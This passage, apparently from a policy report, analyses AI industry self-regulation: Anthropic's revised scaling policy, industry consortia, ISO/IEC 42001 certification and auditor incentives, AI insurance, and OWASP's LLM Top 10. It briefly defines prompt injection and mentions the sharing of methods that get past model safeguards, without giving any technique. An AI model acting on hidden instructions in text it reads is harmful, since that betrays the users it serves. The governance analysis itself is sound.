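The biggest change came in February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic had promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this with plans that the company expected to carry out regardless of what its competitors did, and with promises that depend on what those competitors do.

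Anthropic promises that if it has a clear lead in building a model that crosses the research threshold, it will delay until it has a strong argument that the model is safe. If all its competitors at that level can show strong safety measures, it promises to delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies when a competitor is close behind and careless, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting its rules. A later version adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

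OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 already allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. It can use the clause only after a rival releases such a system, whereas Anthropic changed its policy while acknowledging that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

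### Is competition a good reason to hold back less?

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one Anthropic executive told TIME it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy argues more fully that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models.

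Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer adds a 1% chance of catastrophe and a careless one adds 5%, for a total of about 6%. If the careful developer pauses, the total falls to 5%. Carrying on is safer only if the careful developer's research, example and lobbying reduce the careless one's risk by more than one percentage point. They might, but the careful developer's progress could also push its rival to hurry, which would raise the careless one's risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead gives a company more influence over the industry but "also accelerates the field".

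Anthropic (2026) gave two other reasons when it announced the rewrite. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported to find out had unclear results. Second, Anthropic doubted that it could meet the strictest requirements alone, citing a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

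These reasons depend on knowledge that few outsiders have, which is the best argument for letting developers write the rules. A legislature that had put the 2023 thresholds into law might now be enforcing tests that are no longer informative. But the ambiguity isn't by itself a reason for a weaker promise. Anthropic had already been applying the stricter safeguards when it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, and it could have kept doing so.

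*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. The objection is that developers made these promises precisely for times when keeping them would be expensive. Competition was already intense in 2023, so a promise that lapses under competition mostly covers precautions the company would have taken anyway.

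The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure. The blogger thezvi considered this an oversimplification but not wrong, and asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. Anthropic had hoped in 2023 that its policy would lead other companies to adopt similar ones, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon did. Companies that copied Anthropic's original promise can now follow it in weakening theirs.

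*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The pause contradicts critics who expected the company never to let safety interfere with its business, but it also weakens Anthropic's argument that a single company can't realistically hold back. The announced pause is on release, and Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. Since no rule required the pause, Anthropic can end it whenever it likes.

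### The consortia that developers fund

In the White House commitments, the companies also promised to "establish or join a forum" for shared safety standards. Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. They had probably planned it while negotiating the commitments, in which case they promised the government something they already intended to do.

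Amazon and Meta joined the forum in 2024. Members pay fees to support it, and their representatives make up its board. A company has to develop frontier models to join, so civil society groups and businesses that buy AI can be consulted but can't vote. The forum and several philanthropists also set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research.

The forum's issue brief on the components of frontier AI safety frameworks shows how members can shape one another's rules. After Seoul, the companies had until February 2025 to publish their frameworks. In November 2024, the forum published the brief, which draws on its members' experience to describe what a framework should contain. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft then published their own frameworks in February. So the companies that had to meet the Seoul commitment also helped define how to meet it. But the brief also meant that a company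 writing its first framework could learn from those that had already tried, and common headings make frameworks easier to compare.

Developers have a stronger reason to cooperate on security. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. A method that gets past one model's safeguards may work on others, so each company benefits from a warning and loses little by giving one. Outsiders can't easily judge how much the members share, because publishing a working attack would help attackers.

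The Coalition for Secure AI, which started in July 2024, deals with more ordinary security problems, such as tampering with the software and data that go into an AI system. Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and PayPal were its leading sponsors, and Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI also joined at the start. OASIS, an established standards organisation, hosts the coalition. Sponsors sit on the governing board, and a technical committee oversees the working groups. People from outside the sponsoring companies can also contribute.

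Google had published its Secure AI Framework a year before the coalition began. In 2025 it donated the framework's data on risks and controls to the coalition, where a working group develops them as a shared risk map. Other companies got a free catalogue that they could correct and extend, while Google benefited from a starting draft organised around its own categories. Büthe and Mattli found this kind of advantage in standards committees. Anyone can inspect the public version, so a competitor at least has a chance to notice if a category favours Google too much.

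Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016. Companies paid for its early work, and charitable foundations later contributed. Its founders promised non-profits the same number of board seats as companies, and non-profits eventually made up most of its partners.

The Partnership on AI drew up its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* with more than 40 organisations, including developers, universities and civil society groups, and released a version for public comment in October 2023. A developer selects its model's capability and planned type of release, and receives a matching list of practices. For frontier models, the guidance recommended starting with staged releases and restricted access. That advice has a safety rationale, because a developer can't recall a model once anyone can download it. It was also easier to follow for companies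 that sold access to closed models than for those that gave their models away.

Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. In its letter, it said that civil society's role there was shrinking and that it had found no sign that membership had changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. This is one organisation's account, and other civil society groups stayed. The Partnership could only advise its members, so a non-profit that won an argument there still depended on the companies to act on it. A company gets some credit for meeting its critics even if it ignores them afterwards, and resigning is one of the few ways a critic can withdraw that credit.

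### Credibility, influence and recruits

Governments reward companies for writing rules by inviting them to help decide what happens next. According to Basu, the 2026 accord made self-regulation Washington's official response to an alarming run of AI safety failures. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". Signing a one-page promise is an easy way for companies that don't want a law to make one seem less urgent, although the accord leaves room for future "laws or regulations".

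Companies can also influence the law by giving legislators a format to copy. Anthropic credits its policy and similar ones with informing California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice, all of which call for published frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also describes company frameworks as a foundation for regulation in all three places. The frameworks came first, which is consistent with this account. A legislature that requires a company to publish a framework may still let the company decide how strict the framework is.

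Anthropic has also asked for more legislation. In November 2026 Amodei proposed a law that would require, among other things, embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access much like an employee's. Anthropic had already begun working with such evaluators, so the requirement would burden it less than a competitor that had to start from nothing. DuPont made a similar move when it volunteered to give up CFCs. But a company that sincerely believed competition stopped it from being careful alone would likely make the same proposal. To tell these motives apart, one would have to see whether Anthropic also supports rules that would burden it more than its rivals.

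Amodei adds recruitment, a motive that theories of regulation tend to overlook. When new employees chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is an anecdote from a chief executive who has an interest in promoting his company. But skilled researchers are scarce and can easily change jobs, so their preferences could plausibly matter even where customers don't read the policy. Candidates can respond only to practices they can see from outside, so recruitment gives a developer more reason to publish an impressive framework than to spend money on safeguards that candidates won't see.

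## What do consultancies, certifiers and insurers gain from the rules they help to write?

AI developers write rules mainly for themselves, whereas consultancies and certifiers gain most from rules that many other companies adopt but few can apply without help. Insurers differ because they may have to pay when something goes wrong. Any of the three can earn a little from drafting the rules, as the contractors for the EU's Code of Practice did, but most of the money comes later, from the companies that use them.

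### From a published text to a certificate

Suppose a hospital asks a small firm that sells staff-scheduling software whether it has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The firm buys a copy of the standard and perhaps sends a manager on a course. It then pays a consultancy for a gap assessment, which compares the firm's practices with each requirement and lists what is missing. The consultancy can also sell the firm the missing items, such as a register of its AI systems, risk assessments and written policies.

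Next the firm hires a certifier. KPMG's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Build trust in AI* (2025) describes a two-stage audit, which first checks the firm's documents and then checks whether staff follow them. After correcting any failures, the firm receives a certificate that lasts three years. The certifier returns for a smaller surveillance audit in each of the next two years, and then the cycle starts again. The hospital normally sees the certificate but not the audit report.

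The wording of the standard affects what each seller can earn:

| Step | Who earns | Effect of a vague, procedural or often revised text | Effect of a lax text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and training | Standards body, trainers | Each revision sells new copies and courses | Little direct effect |
| Gap assessment | Consultancy | Firms can't easily judge their own compliance, so they pay for an opinion | Fewer gaps to find |
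| Remediation | Consultancy | Procedures need documents and records that somebody has to produce | Less work to sell |
| Audit | Certifier | Procedures are easy to check, but vague wording invites disputes | More firms pass, so more apply |
| Showing the certificate | The certified firm | Customers can't tell what the certificate means | Customers eventually stop trusting it |

A consultancy is paid before the certificate is issued, so it loses little if customers later decide that the certificate is worthless. A certifier has more to lose because it needs clients to renew. A lax standard may bring it more clients for a few years and then none. Potoski and Prakash described this problem in their theory of clubs.

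This is an inference from incentives. To show that consultants had made a particular AI standard vaguer, someone would have to compare its drafts. A standard may also be vague for innocent reasons. ISO/IEC 42001 has to suit banks, hospitals and chatbot makers, so it can't be very specific about any of them.

### The market for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

ISO does not license the companies that certify against its standards. The main check on them is accreditation, in which a separate body assesses whether a certifier is competent and impartial. Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* advertises the company's accreditation by Accredia, the Italian accreditation body. But accreditation isn't compulsory, and KPMG tells potential clients only that certifiers "may be accredited". A hospital that wants to know what a supplier's certificate is worth has to look up both the certifier and the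 accreditor.

Certifiers were auditing AI management systems before ISO had set requirements for certifiers doing that work. ISO (2025) published those requirements, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025, about 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001 itself. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, had announced an accredited certificate for four of its AI services in November 2024. Its auditors could follow only the general standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which has no requirements specific to AI.

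ISO/IEC 42006 requires a certifier to define what its auditors must know about AI, the relevant law and the client's line of business. A mandatory annex covers how long an audit should take, which in the final draft depends partly on how many people at the client work on AI systems. A baseline like this makes it harder for certifiers to compete by rushing audits. It also protects their fees, since they charge largely for auditors' time.

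There are no reliable figures for the price of an audit. KPMG's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (2026) lists the likely costs (gap assessments, consulting or coaching, auditors' fees and possibly new IT systems) but gives no amounts. ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for the 31-page rulebook, ISO/IEC 42006.

The number of certificates is also uncertain, because ISO keeps no official worldwide count. NovelVista, a training company, cites estimates of about 350 certified organisations by mid-2026, while ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, put the number below 500 early that year. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, but they would presumably have given much higher figures if they were inflating them. For comparison, GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives 96,709 valid certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the equivalent standard for information security, and about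 1.47 million for ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management.

So certifiers are investing in a market that is still tiny. If just 5% of the organisations with an ISO/IEC 27001 security certificate added one for AI, they would create more than 4,800 new certificates, roughly ten times the current number of AI certificates. This may be why BSI, a large British certifier, markets ISO/IEC 42001 specifically to companies that already hold the security certificate, telling them that the new one signals "leadership, not just compliance".

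Certified companies make bolder claims. MarTech Series reported that IAS, which measures online advertising, said its certificate demonstrated to customers that its use of AI was "safe, responsible and transparent". But a management system certificate can't show that any particular product is safe. AWS announced in November 2025 that its first surveillance audit had produced no findings. One would expect that result from either a well-run company or an undemanding audit, and customers can't tell from the announcement which it was.

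Sellers also use the EU AI Act to create urgency. ISMS.online calls ISO/IEC 42001 "the leading candidate" for demonstrating conformity with the Act, even though the Commission had found it unsuitable and asked for a different standard.

### Keeping advice apart from auditing

A company that designed a client's management system would be judging its own work if it then certified that system. In addition to the limits on consultancy in ISO/IEC 17021-1, the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 bars a certifier from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. The certifier also can't carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection" or "assessment".

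A certifier may still teach public courses if it sticks to generic, publicly available information. It may check in advance whether a client is ready for an audit, and during the audit it may point out room for improvement as long as it doesn't recommend a specific solution.

KPMG's Swiss firm advertises certification and consulting in the same brochure. It describes itself as one of the first accredited certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, and it also offers to analyse a client's gaps and design "a tailored AIMS" (AI management system). It doesn't claim that one client can buy both, and the small print warns that some services may not be permissible for organisations that KPMG audits. But the brochure doesn't specify which services a certification client would have to buy elsewhere.

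KPMG also sells a "pre-audit" to identify gaps before the formal audit. Under the draft rules, a certifier may check a client's readiness, but the check may not lead to company-specific advice or justify a shorter certification audit. Whether a pre-audit is acceptable therefore depends on what the auditor tells the client in private, which is hard for an accreditor to monitor.

KPMG is also a customer. KPMG (2025) announced that its international organisation had earned the certificate, following member firms in Australia, Spain, India and the United States. This probably gives its advisers useful experience of the process, and it gives KPMG a third reason to want the certificate to be widely respected.

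A consultancy and a certifier can depend on each other even when they are separate companies. A consultancy that promises its clients a certificate has a reason to recommend lenient certifiers, and a certifier that wants referrals has a reason to be lenient. Banning companies from advising and certifying the same client doesn't remove these incentives.

### BSI's several roles

BSI is both the United Kingdom's national standards body and a certifier. As the standards body, it organises British participation in international and European standards work and publishes the British editions. As a certifier, it competes for clients. In the webinar *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), BSI staff reported more than 80,000 clients, 160,000 people trained in 2025 and 242,000 audit days, across all subjects and not just AI. The webinar ended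 with a list of what BSI sells: standards, training, "pre-certifications", certification and AI performance testing.

BSI was the first certifier that the United Kingdom's accreditation service accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). BSI also holds Dutch and American accreditations. In its online shop, it sells ISO/IEC 42006, the rules that certifiers such as BSI must follow, and describes the field as "a new certification market".

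In July 2026 these roles overlapped in EN 18286, the quality management standard that the Commission had requested for providers of high-risk AI. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) credits experts from BSI and other national bodies with leading the work. Certification bodies took part, along with AI companies, regulators, academics and civil society groups. Certifiers therefore helped write a standard they hope to sell audits against. They also know better than most people which requirements an auditor can check, so excluding them would have lost useful expertise.

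BSI's descriptions of the standard varied within a few days. On 21 July, Naderi and colleagues listed it as unpublished and not yet cited in the EU's Official Journal, and said the presumption of conformity would come with the citation. On 23 July, BSI's press release described the standard as "providing presumption of conformity" without mentioning this condition. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), published the next day, claimed only that the standard could provide "a practical basis" for showing how a company controls its AI work. A company that read only the press release could easily have bought the standard for a legal benefit that depended on a further decision.

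The webinar contained a larger overstatement. According to one slide, any provider or deployer of high-risk AI in the EU would have to undergo a third-party assessment. Article 43 of the Act lets providers assess their own systems for most of the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment software, and companies that only use such systems don't need a conformity assessment. The slide advertised BSI's testing service, which would benefit if people believed the claim, although the error may have been an honest mistake.

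The same presenters also gave advice that was less obviously good for sales. They told holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates that the standard doesn't cover several of the Act's requirements, including the reporting of serious incidents. This was accurate, though it also gave those clients a reason to buy another certificate. Another warning could only reduce BSI's sales. The presenters said that for a company with no high-risk AI, certification to EN 18286 could come close to "an empty statement" unless the company declared clearly what the certification covered.

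BSI's commercial interest is well documented, but a motive alone doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

### When the audited company pays

Even when advice is separated from auditing, the client still chooses and pays its auditor. A strict certifier may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. It also has a reputation to protect, but it shares much of it with every other company that issues the same certificate.

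Suppose a client is worth €20,000 to its certifier over three years and will leave if it fails the audit. If the certifier passes it anyway, the damage to the certificate's reputation loses all certifiers a combined €60,000 in future business. With 20 equally large certifiers in the market, the lenient one loses only €3,000 of that and keeps the €20,000. Each certifier therefore gains by being lenient, even though they would all be better off if everyone were strict. Accreditation is supposed to deter leniency because a lenient certifier could lose its whole business, but this works only if the accreditor finds out.

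Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when the client no longer chooses or pays the auditor. They worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. Auditors needed certification, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

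The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed about half in a reformed system and left the rest under the usual one. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
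3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew that these back-checks might happen but not when.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

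Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the usual system so that the researchers could compare the two groups.

| Measure | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | about 5% |

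Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed one, so it is unlikely that the reform had simply attracted more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, mostly because water pollution fell. The reduction came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's focus on extreme violations, which gave the worst polluters the most reason to fear an accurate audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of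 cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over.

The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimated effect, and when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They also couldn't separate the effects of the reform's four parts, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Auditors' reported readings jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but this comparison wasn't randomised.

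### From factories to AI companies

The same conflict of interest exists in AI, because companies that want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues mention that ISO 14001 certification works this way too, and they knew of no market where someone other than the audited company hired the auditor. Their experiment is good evidence that formal safeguards can fail when an auditor's income depends on pleasing the client.

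The 29% from Gujarat can't be used to estimate how many AI certificates are undeserved. Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the plants there all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Large international certifiers have more to lose from a scandal, and accreditors inspect their work. Duflo and colleagues think auditors have better incentives in markets with a few large firms, but they add that American experience shows this isn't enough without oversight.

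Back-checks would also be harder for AI audits than for pollution audits. A second team can measure the same chimney and compare the numbers with a legal limit, but an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor has to judge whether a company's risk assessment is adequate, and two competent auditors might honestly disagree. Paying auditors for accuracy makes sense only where a second team can check their findings against facts, such as whether a company kept the logs it claimed to keep or whether a model's error rate matches its documentation. Even then, the company may have updated the model before the second team arrives.

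The biggest difference is that Gujarat's plants risked closure if they skipped an audit, although about 30% still failed to submit a report in a given year. A company that dislikes its assigned AI auditor can give up the certificate or pick another scheme without risking closure. Random assignment would probably work only if customers or the law required that particular certificate. AI auditors may also need longer than a year with each client, because learning how a company builds its systems takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors for the same reason.

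### When the rule's author sells insurance

An insurer has a reason to care about accuracy even when its client is paying. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up in San Francisco, wants to use this incentive. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. AIUC's launch announcement, *The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15M* (2025), argued that businesses hesitate to use AI agents because they don't know which ones to trust or who will be accountable for mistakes.

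AIUC wrote its own standard, AIUC-1, for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. They address specific failures such as prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. According to a favourable profile, *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, AIUC offers audits and adversarial testing against the standard, and insurance tied to the results. In February 2026 it announced a policy for ElevenLabs, a maker of AI voices, that covers leaked data and financial losses from false statements by its agents (TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs*, 2026, based on an interview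 with AIUC's chief executive).

Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies for up to $1 million each, and a weak standard raises the yearly chance of a full claim from 1% to 3%. The insurer can then expect to pay out $3 million a year instead of $1 million. A certifier using the same standard would collect the same audit fees as before, at least until customers noticed. The insurer can also learn from claims which tests are useful. If companies that passed a test make as many claims as those that failed it, the test does little to predict claims. A new product has few claims to learn from, so at first insurers have to set premiums largely by judgement.

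This argument applies to whoever pays the claims, and according to TBPN Digest, established insurers back AIUC's policies. If AIUC earns mainly from audits and commissions, its position is closer to a certifier's than it first appears, because it makes money on each new client while others bear most of the losses. But those insurers can withdraw if the losses are too high, and they have better information about failed audits than a hospital looking at a certificate.

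An insurer also cares only about harm it has to pay for. In the example, a failure that does $50 million of damage costs the insurer the same $1 million as one that does $1 million, so it has no financial reason to demand safeguards that only make the largest disasters less severe. It may exclude those disasters from coverage. It can also profit from a risky client by charging a higher premium, whereas a safety standard is supposed to make the client less risky.

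AIUC has other interests as the owner of a standard. If banks or regulators started asking for AIUC-1, demand for its audits and policies would grow. It has already responded to a consultation on AI by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. Its *Response to Consultation* agreed with the board's account of the main benefits and risks. AIUC's investors presumably want it to sign up clients quickly. A demanding standard slows that down, while the losses from a lenient one may not appear for years.

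## Who does the work in volunteer councils, and who pays for it?

Certifiers and insurers charge for applying a rule, but unpaid volunteers write much of the guidance on AI security and ethics. The organisations that publish their work need income, so they sell sponsorship, membership, training or licences. Almost anyone may join, so the volunteers tend to be people who can spare the time.

### Four organisations that rely on volunteers

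The OWASP GenAI Security Project writes about attacks on AI applications and is best known for its Top 10 list of risks for applications built on large language models. The Cloud Security Alliance began with cloud computing and now also publishes security controls for AI. ForHumanity, a non-profit that Ryan Carrier founded in 2016, drafts criteria for auditing AI systems. IEEE's 7000 series of standards covers ethical matters such as transparency.

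| Organisation | Who may take part | Who leads or decides | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP GenAI Security Project | Anyone | Initiative leads, a core team and a board | Sponsorship |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Individuals, and companies that pay for membership | Working-group chairs and the alliance's staff | Membership, training, licences, assurance listings |
| ForHumanity | Anyone who accepts its code of conduct | Carrier and senior volunteers | Licences for its criteria, auditors' exams |
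| IEEE (ethics standards) | Anyone, in most working groups | Working groups draft, a wider ballot votes, and a board approves | Standards, training, the CertifAIEd certification scheme |

Joining OWASP's project is much easier than gaining a vote in it. OWASP's *Project Governance* lets any member propose a change, which normally passes if nobody objects within 72 hours. If members can't agree, the decision goes to the initiative's leader, then to the core team and finally to the board. Only these people have binding votes, and the board can also rewrite the rules on its own. OWASP (2026) reported more than 30,000 members in September, but it was counting people on LinkedIn, most of whom have no binding vote.

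OWASP's *Core Team Member* page lists staff of the software companies SAP and Salesforce, the security vendors Cybeats and Zenity, and the health insurer UnitedHealth. The project's wider expert groups include people from Microsoft, Cisco and NIST, the American government's standards agency.

Sponsors pay between $7,500 a year, for a start-up at the silver level, and $35,000, for a large company at the gold level, according to OWASP's *Sponsorship Comittment* page. In return, according to OWASP's *Become A Sponsor*, they get their logo on each document, joint webinars and badges for their own websites, but no influence over governance. The Coalition for Secure AI separates sponsorship from governance less strictly, because its sponsors sit on the board. OWASP's separate AI Exchange project is also less strict, as OWASP lists a chance to help develop "global AI security guidelines, standards,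 and regulations" among the benefits of sponsoring it.

The Cloud Security Alliance advertises access more bluntly. Its *Industry Leadership* page offers corporate members "a seat in the rooms where the controls get written". Membership costs $9,000 under the *CSA Corporate Membership Agreement* and includes training licences, discounts on licensing the controls and eligibility to become an auditor under the alliance's STAR assurance programme. A security company could therefore help write a control, train its staff in it and later audit other companies against it. The alliance also sells analysts' help with applying its frameworks, so, like a consultancy, it has some reason to want frameworks that are hard to apply alone.

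The alliance also takes over frameworks that other people have started. In April 2026 its non-profit CSAI Foundation announced that it would become the steward of the Agentic Trust Framework, a set of rules for AI agents by Josh Woodruff, founder of the company MassiveScale.AI. Woodruff would continue to lead the work.

ForHumanity separates drafting from auditing more fully. Volunteers write the criteria, and outside auditors buy licences to use them. ForHumanity doesn't sell audits, but its licences become more valuable if governments or large customers ask for its criteria.

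Participants in most of IEEE's ethics working groups serve as individuals rather than as company delegates, but must disclose their employers. Alan Winfield, a robotics professor in Bristol, led the group behind IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. IEEE gives away several of these standards and earns money from related training and certification.

### How OWASP made the 2026 Top 10

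ChatGPT wrote most of the first draft of the Top 10. In O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, the project's founder, Steve Wilson, recalls collecting research on LLM security in spring 2023 and using ChatGPT to summarise it. Wilson then gave the model examples from OWASP's older list of web application risks and asked for a draft in the same format. Jeff Williams, who wrote the original web list, encouraged the idea without knowing that ChatGPT had written most of the text.

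Volunteers played a much larger part in later editions. They proposed 34 entries for the 2025 list, and OWASP (2024) opened voting in June 2024. The core team then merged overlapping entries. In October, members chose ten risks from a shortlist of 12, and the finished list came out in November. OWASP (2024) published the raw results of the first round online, which let outsiders check the count.

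The 2026 edition began with another survey, which OWASP (2026) advertised in its February newsletter. The edition came out in early August. Wilson led the work with Rock Lambros, according to Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*. Both work for security companies. Wilson is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, and Lambros is director of AI standards and governance at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents.

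For the first time, the project checked the vote against a large set of incidents. It gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, and automated classifiers sorted the 6,639 that had enough detail. The vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project's leaders said a single noisy year of data shouldn't override practitioners' judgement.

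The vote and the incidents disagreed most about prompt injection and misinformation, as Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes:

| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Vote and incidents compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten on incidents alone |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Full agreement |
| Excessive agency (giving a model too many tools, permissions or too much freedom) | 6 | 3 | Close agreement |
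| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top on incidents |

OWASP explained the low count for prompt injection by arguing that teams "fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. This is plausible, and companies also have little reason to report that someone tricked an internal chatbot. But the explanation makes the top ranking hard to disprove, because OWASP could cite either a high or a low count in support of it. A better test would compare similar applications with and without defences.

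The three-to-one weighting doesn't fully explain the order either. If sensitive information disclosure came second on both measures, its average rank is 2. Prompt injection came first in the vote but eleventh or lower on incidents, so its weighted average rank is at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, which would put it behind sensitive information disclosure. Prompt injection could still come first if the project averaged scores instead of ranks and prompt injection won the vote by a wide margin.

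Excessive agency climbed further up the rankings than most risks, which suited Zenity, a vendor that profits from concern about agents. Zenity employs one of the edition's two leaders. Its co-founder, Michael Bargury, belongs to one of the project's expert groups and praised the new ranking in OWASP's press release. But the incidents also supported the higher rank, and there is no sign that the list would have looked different without Zenity.

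### How vendors use the list

Within two weeks of the new list's release, security companies began using it to advertise their products. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) linked Akamai's AI firewall to excessive agency and to hidden context exposure, the leaking of instructions and tool descriptions that users aren't supposed to see. The post also announced a coming feature to detect people probing for such information. Akamai had researched this kind of probing before the list came out, so OWASP may not have inspired the feature, but the list gave Akamai a familiar category to sell it under.

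Trend Micro, a gold sponsor, goes further and tells customers in *Top 10 for LLM & Gen AI Project Ranked by OWASP* that it sets the priorities for its security platform partly by the Top 10. A table in its *Stay Ahead of AI Threats* matches Trend Micro products to nine of the ten risks on the 2025 list. Such a table shows which problems a product is meant to address but not how well it works, so a filter that stops 5% of prompt injections can appear in the same row as one that stops 95%.

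OWASP also runs a directory of security products, the *AI Security Landscape*. When a researcher consulted it, it listed 238 commercial products and 40 open-source ones, and carried a warning that a listing is not an endorsement. Vendors submit their own entries, which OWASP reviews for accuracy. Mindgard (2025) announced in a press release that it had "been recognized" in an earlier guide of this kind. A customer who saw only the press release could easily mistake the listing for an award.

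OWASP also makes generous claims about its own influence. In March, OWASP (2026) noted that larger companies had bought five of its former sponsors and took this as a sign of its frameworks' "foundational role" in the AI security market. The buyers may simply have wanted the start-ups' products and engineers.

### Who can afford to volunteer

Volunteers may want both to protect the public and to further their careers. OWASP names contributors in the documents they work on, which helps them find jobs and speaking invitations. The Cloud Security Alliance awards the title of Research Fellow to people who have volunteered for 100 hours, contributed substantially to a publication and supplied two references. A published framework can also bring in clients for consultants. Lambros, for instance, works for Zenity and runs a cybersecurity governance consultancy.

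Employers benefit too. Fujitsu's head of security research said in OWASP's March announcement that the company contributes to the guidelines and uses the project's work to develop its own scanning tools. Its staff can learn about a new category early and argue for defining it in a way their tools can detect.

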